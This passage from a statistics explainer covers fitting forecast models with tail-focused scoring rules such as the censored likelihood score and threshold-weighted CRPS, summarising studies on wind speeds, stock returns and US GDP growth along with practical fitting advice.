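Suppose outcomes are normal, and a forecaster estimates the mean and standard deviation with the censored likelihood score, focused on outcomes below the 5 per cent quantile. In a large sample, the standard error of the mean is about seven times as large as under maximum likelihood. The errors in the two parameters partly cancel when estimating the 5 per cent quantile, but its standard error is still 38 per cent larger than under maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to losing almost half the data.

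This comparison is with maximum likelihood, which makes the best use of a large sample when the model is right. The CRPS uses the sample less efficiently, so weighting it towards the tail can help even when the model is right. In their study of extreme wind speeds, Wessel and colleagues simulated 1,000 outcomes from a mixture of a normal and a heavy-tailed distribution, then estimated the normal's centre and the other distribution's tail index. Fitting with the CRPS gave a good estimate of the centre but couldn't identify the tail index, while fitting with the threshold-weighted CRPS gave a good estimate of the tail index but couldn't identify the centre.

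### When the model is wrong

A wrong model can't fit the whole distribution, so the choice of score determines which part it fits best. Suppose growth has a skewed two-piece normal distribution, like those in the Bank of England's fan charts, with standard deviation 3 below 3.6 per cent and 1 above it, but the forecaster assumes a normal distribution. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives the normal with the correct mean and standard deviation, 2.00 and 2.11. Minimising the sum of the quantile scores at the 5 and 10 per cent levels instead gives a normal with mean 2.62 and standard deviation 2.75, which matches both quantiles exactly.

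| Quantile level | True distribution | Normal, maximum likelihood | Normal, fitted to the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.82 | −2.91 | −3.77 |
| 0.05 | −1.90 | −1.47 | −1.90 |
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 2.62 |
| 0.75 | 3.60 | 3.43 | 4.47 |
| 0.95 | 4.88 | 5.48 | 7.14 |

The tail fit is much better in the lower tail, even at the 1 per cent level, which wasn't used in the fitting. But it puts the probability of growth above 6 per cent at 11 per cent, when the true figure is 0.4 per cent. A skewed model fitted by maximum likelihood would avoid this trade-off, so it is worth looking for a better model before changing the score.

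Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, found the same pattern in simulated share returns with negative skew. They fitted a normal model with changing volatility, using a Bayesian method that replaces the likelihood with the censored score. On 2,000 new returns, fitting to the lowest 10 per cent of outcomes improved the censored score for those outcomes by 4 per cent but worsened the equivalent score for the highest 10 per cent by 40 per cent.

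The size of the gain depends on how the model is wrong. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) fitted a similar normal model to several kinds of simulated returns and scored it on 5,000 new ones. The table compares maximum likelihood (ML) with fitting by the censored score for the lowest 10 per cent of outcomes.

| Simulated returns and model | Censored score, ML fit | Censored score, tail fit | CRPS, ML fit | CRPS, tail fit |
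|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 0.376 | 0.377 | 0.624 | 0.625 |
| Shocks nearly normal (Student t, 30 degrees of freedom) | 0.525 | 0.524 | 1.727 | 1.776 |
| Very heavy tails (Student t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 0.568 | 0.520 | 1.248 | 2.120 |
| Very heavy tails, model's mean fixed at zero | 0.568 | 0.565 | 1.248 | 1.257 |

When the tails are very heavy, fitting the model to the tail improves the censored score by 8 per cent but worsens the CRPS by 70 per cent. Fixing the mean at zero removes nearly all of the gain, because the model can then change only its spread, which affects both tails equally. Fitting it to the upper tail then gives an equally good score in the lower tail. Fitting with a tail score therefore helps only if the model is wrong and its parameters can move it closer to the true tail.

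Martin and colleagues calculate that, even in the heavy-tailed case with a free mean, the tail fit's lead over maximum likelihood becomes statistically significant only after more than 1,500 new forecasts.

### Extreme wind speeds

Wessel and colleagues tested the method on real forecasts, using the same British wind data in which a weight on the outcome had badly distorted a fit. Their model uses the average and spread of an 18-run weather ensemble to predict the wind at each station as a normal or logistic distribution cut off at zero. They grouped the stations into four clusters with similar winds, estimated the parameters on 21 months of data, and tested the forecasts on the following 15 months.

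Here the bad tail is the upper one, strong winds. Fitting with the threshold-weighted CRPS improved that score on the test data by an average of about 0.8 per cent with the threshold at the 80th percentile, and 1.3 per cent at the 90th. The ordinary CRPS got worse, and with the threshold at the 90th percentile it worsened by an average of 3.6 per cent for the normal version and 2.9 per cent for the logistic one. The ordinary CRPS is the sum of the parts above and below the threshold, so the forecasts lost more on ordinary winds than they gained on strong ones. Clusters and thresholds with larger gains in the weighted score also tended to have larger losses in the ordinary CRPS.

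They tried two remedies. The first is to minimise a mixed score,

CRPS + γ × twCRPS

where γ sets the emphasis on the tail. This is itself a threshold-weighted CRPS, with weight 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it, so it is strictly proper. With γ = 20, the normal version kept nearly all of the tail gain and its loss in CRPS fell from 3.6 to 1.6 per cent.

The second remedy is to fit the model twice, once with each score, and blend the two forecast distributions:

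F = λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₂

where F₁ comes from the ordinary CRPS and F₂ from the threshold-weighted one. With λ = 0.6, the blend kept most of the tail gain and avoided most of the loss. A forecaster can change λ later without refitting anything, whereas a new γ requires a new fit. But blending widens the forecasts, which is a drawback if they are already wide enough.

These gains were small and depended on pooling many stations. For a single station, 21 months of data contain only about 64 days above the 90th percentile, and the model has eight parameters. Fitting to the tail at a single station improved the tail score little or not at all. Improving the score took more stations at the higher threshold than at the lower one, and more at both thresholds when only a year of data was available.

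### Adding a penalty for poor tail calibration

A better tail score doesn't guarantee good tail calibration, so *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) compares the mixed score with a direct penalty for miscalibration in the tail. The penalty combines the occurrence and severity checks described earlier. Penalising errors in severity alone made the forecasts much worse on every other measure.

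They used three-day forecasts for the same stations and a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile. Besides the regression model, they tried a neural network that outputs a normal distribution cut off at zero, and a generative network that outputs 250 simulated wind speeds. They always kept the ordinary CRPS in the fit, because a score that ignores everything below the threshold can give several sets of parameters the same best score.

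The table shows the change relative to fitting with the CRPS alone. For the two networks, the figures are averages over 100 training runs.

| Model | Term added to the CRPS | Improvement in CRPS | Improvement in twCRPS | Reduction in tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | twCRPS | −0.09% | 0.12% | 45% |
| Regression | Calibration penalty | −4.77% | −1.16% | 65% |
| Neural network | twCRPS | −0.11% | 0.28% | 49% |
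| Neural network | Calibration penalty | −0.12% | −0.73% | 2% |
| Generative network | twCRPS | −0.15% | 0.43% | 49% |
| Generative network | Calibration penalty | −0.98% | −2.03% | 57% |

The mixed score looks like the better choice. It nearly halves the tail miscalibration while barely worsening the CRPS, whereas the direct penalty worsens even the threshold-weighted score.

The 100 networks trained on the CRPS alone differed only in the randomness of training. Their CRPS values were nearly identical, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor, as it was for the first network. Someone who trains one network and checks only its CRPS therefore can't tell how well calibrated its tail is. Both added terms made the runs much more alike in the tail.

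### Combining volatility models

A forecaster with several models can use a tail score only to set their weights in a combination, without changing the models' parameters. *Combining density forecasts using focused scoring rules*, by Opschoor, van Dijk and van der Wel, gives an example in which the true distribution has standard deviation 2 below zero and 1 above. The two forecasts are normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The log score gives the wider forecast a weight of two thirds, while the censored score for the lowest 15 per cent of outcomes gives it all the weight.

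The lowest 15 per cent of outcomes are those below −2.43. The log-score blend assigns them a probability of only 7.8 per cent, and the censored-score choice assigns them 11.3 per cent. Both forecasts are symmetric about zero, so they assign the same probabilities to outcomes above 2.43, where the true probability is 0.5 per cent. The censored-score choice is therefore 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the blend in the lower tail and 3.5 points less accurate in the upper tail.

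They then combined 18 volatility models for daily returns on the S&P 500, Dow Jones, FTSE and Nikkei indexes from 2000 to mid-2013. Each day they chose the weights that gave the best average score over the previous 750 forecasts and applied them to the next day. They set the threshold at the 15 or 25 per cent quantile of recent returns because a lower one would have left too few outcomes below it, and even the 15 per cent quantile leaves only about 112 of the 750.

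Four indexes and two thresholds give eight comparisons. The table shows how often each method stayed in the model confidence set at the 10 per cent significance level when judged by the censored score on the following days.

| How the weights were set | Times in the set, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Best censored score | 8 |
| Best log score | 4 |
| Best threshold-weighted CRPS | 4 |
| Equal weights | 1 |
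| In proportion to each model's past likelihood | 8 |

The censored score did better than the threshold-weighted CRPS at choosing weights, as it did at separating models in the S&P 500 study by de Punder and colleagues. But the last method, which doesn't focus on the tail, also stayed in every set. The censored-score weights also remained in the set under the ordinary log score, so they did not clearly worsen forecasts of the rest of the distribution. One likely reason is that all 18 models had already been fitted to the whole distribution by maximum likelihood.

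The results for Value-at-Risk are weaker. At the 1 per cent level, the censored-score combinations passed tests of both the number and the timing of breaches on all four indexes, and no other method did so at both thresholds. On the S&P 500, returns fell below the 1 per cent quantile on 25 days with censored-score weights and 31 days with log-score weights, compared with about 19 expected. Equal weights came closer, with 21 days, but failed on the Nikkei. No method had a significantly better quantile score than the others, so passing every test is modest evidence of better risk figures.

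Loaiza-Maya and colleagues tested expected shortfall, which Opschoor and colleagues did not, using single models of the S&P 500 and the US dollar index. Fitting the models to the tail brought the frequency of Value-at-Risk breaches closer to the intended level in every case, and improved expected shortfall forecasts in many cases but not all.

### Different weights for each quantile of US growth

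One model may forecast the median well and another the lower tail, which a single weight per model cannot reflect. *Quantile density combination* (Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan, 2022) gives each model a separate weight at each quantile level, inversely proportional to its past quantile score at that level. The paper combines quantile regressions that forecast US GDP growth from predictors such as financial conditions, consumer sentiment and residential investment, and tests the forecasts over the period from 1993 to early 2020.

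They conclude that their combination beats the standard ones in every part of the distribution, but their results for the next quarter don't support this. With the standard lower-tail weight, three of the five rival combinations scored 2 to 4 per cent better than the new combination, and the regression on credit spreads alone scored 9 per cent better. A year ahead, the new combination had the best lower-tail score, significantly better than two rivals but only 1 or 2 per cent better than the closest two.

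The competing methods combined ordinary linear regressions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the weights from that of quantile regression. The weights may have contributed little, because they would have been close to equal, ranging only from 15 to 18 per cent, if Aastveit and colleagues had based them on the six models' overall lower-tail scores for the next quarter. The lowest quantile level is 10 per cent, so the results provide no evidence about the worst tenth of outcomes.

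In simulations with two models, the new combination performed better only after about 200 forecasts, which would take 50 years to collect at one per quarter. It needed about 350 when it used ten quantile levels instead of five. The simulated data came from estimated quantile regressions, which favours the method.

### Practical rules for fitting

**The number of tail outcomes matters more than the total number of observations.** Forty years of quarterly growth contain 16 quarters below the 10 per cent quantile, probably from only a few recessions. These are too few to estimate a model from the tail alone. Pooling similar series helps, as it did for the wind stations, but it helps less when the same storm or crisis hits all of them.

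A mixed score keeps the rest of the distribution in the fit, so it is safer than a pure tail score. A moderate threshold is also safer than an extreme one. In the first wind study, models fitted with a threshold at the 80th percentile had better tail calibration than those fitted at the 90th.

**Model comparisons should report which score was used for fitting.** If one model was fitted with the threshold-weighted CRPS and its rival by maximum likelihood, the first may have a better threshold-weighted CRPS because of the fitting method rather than the model. Fitting both models both ways separates the two effects. It also helps to judge the results by calibration and a second score, since the fitting didn't directly optimize either.

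**The final test needs data that played no part in the fit.** A model fitted by minimising a score will look good on that score in the same data. Choosing γ and λ, and the threshold if the forecaster tries several, also requires separate data. The forecaster can estimate the parameters on the earliest years, choose the settings on the next few, and keep the last years for a single final comparison. With only two or three recessions on record, there may be too little data for all three steps, and fixing the settings in advance is then better.
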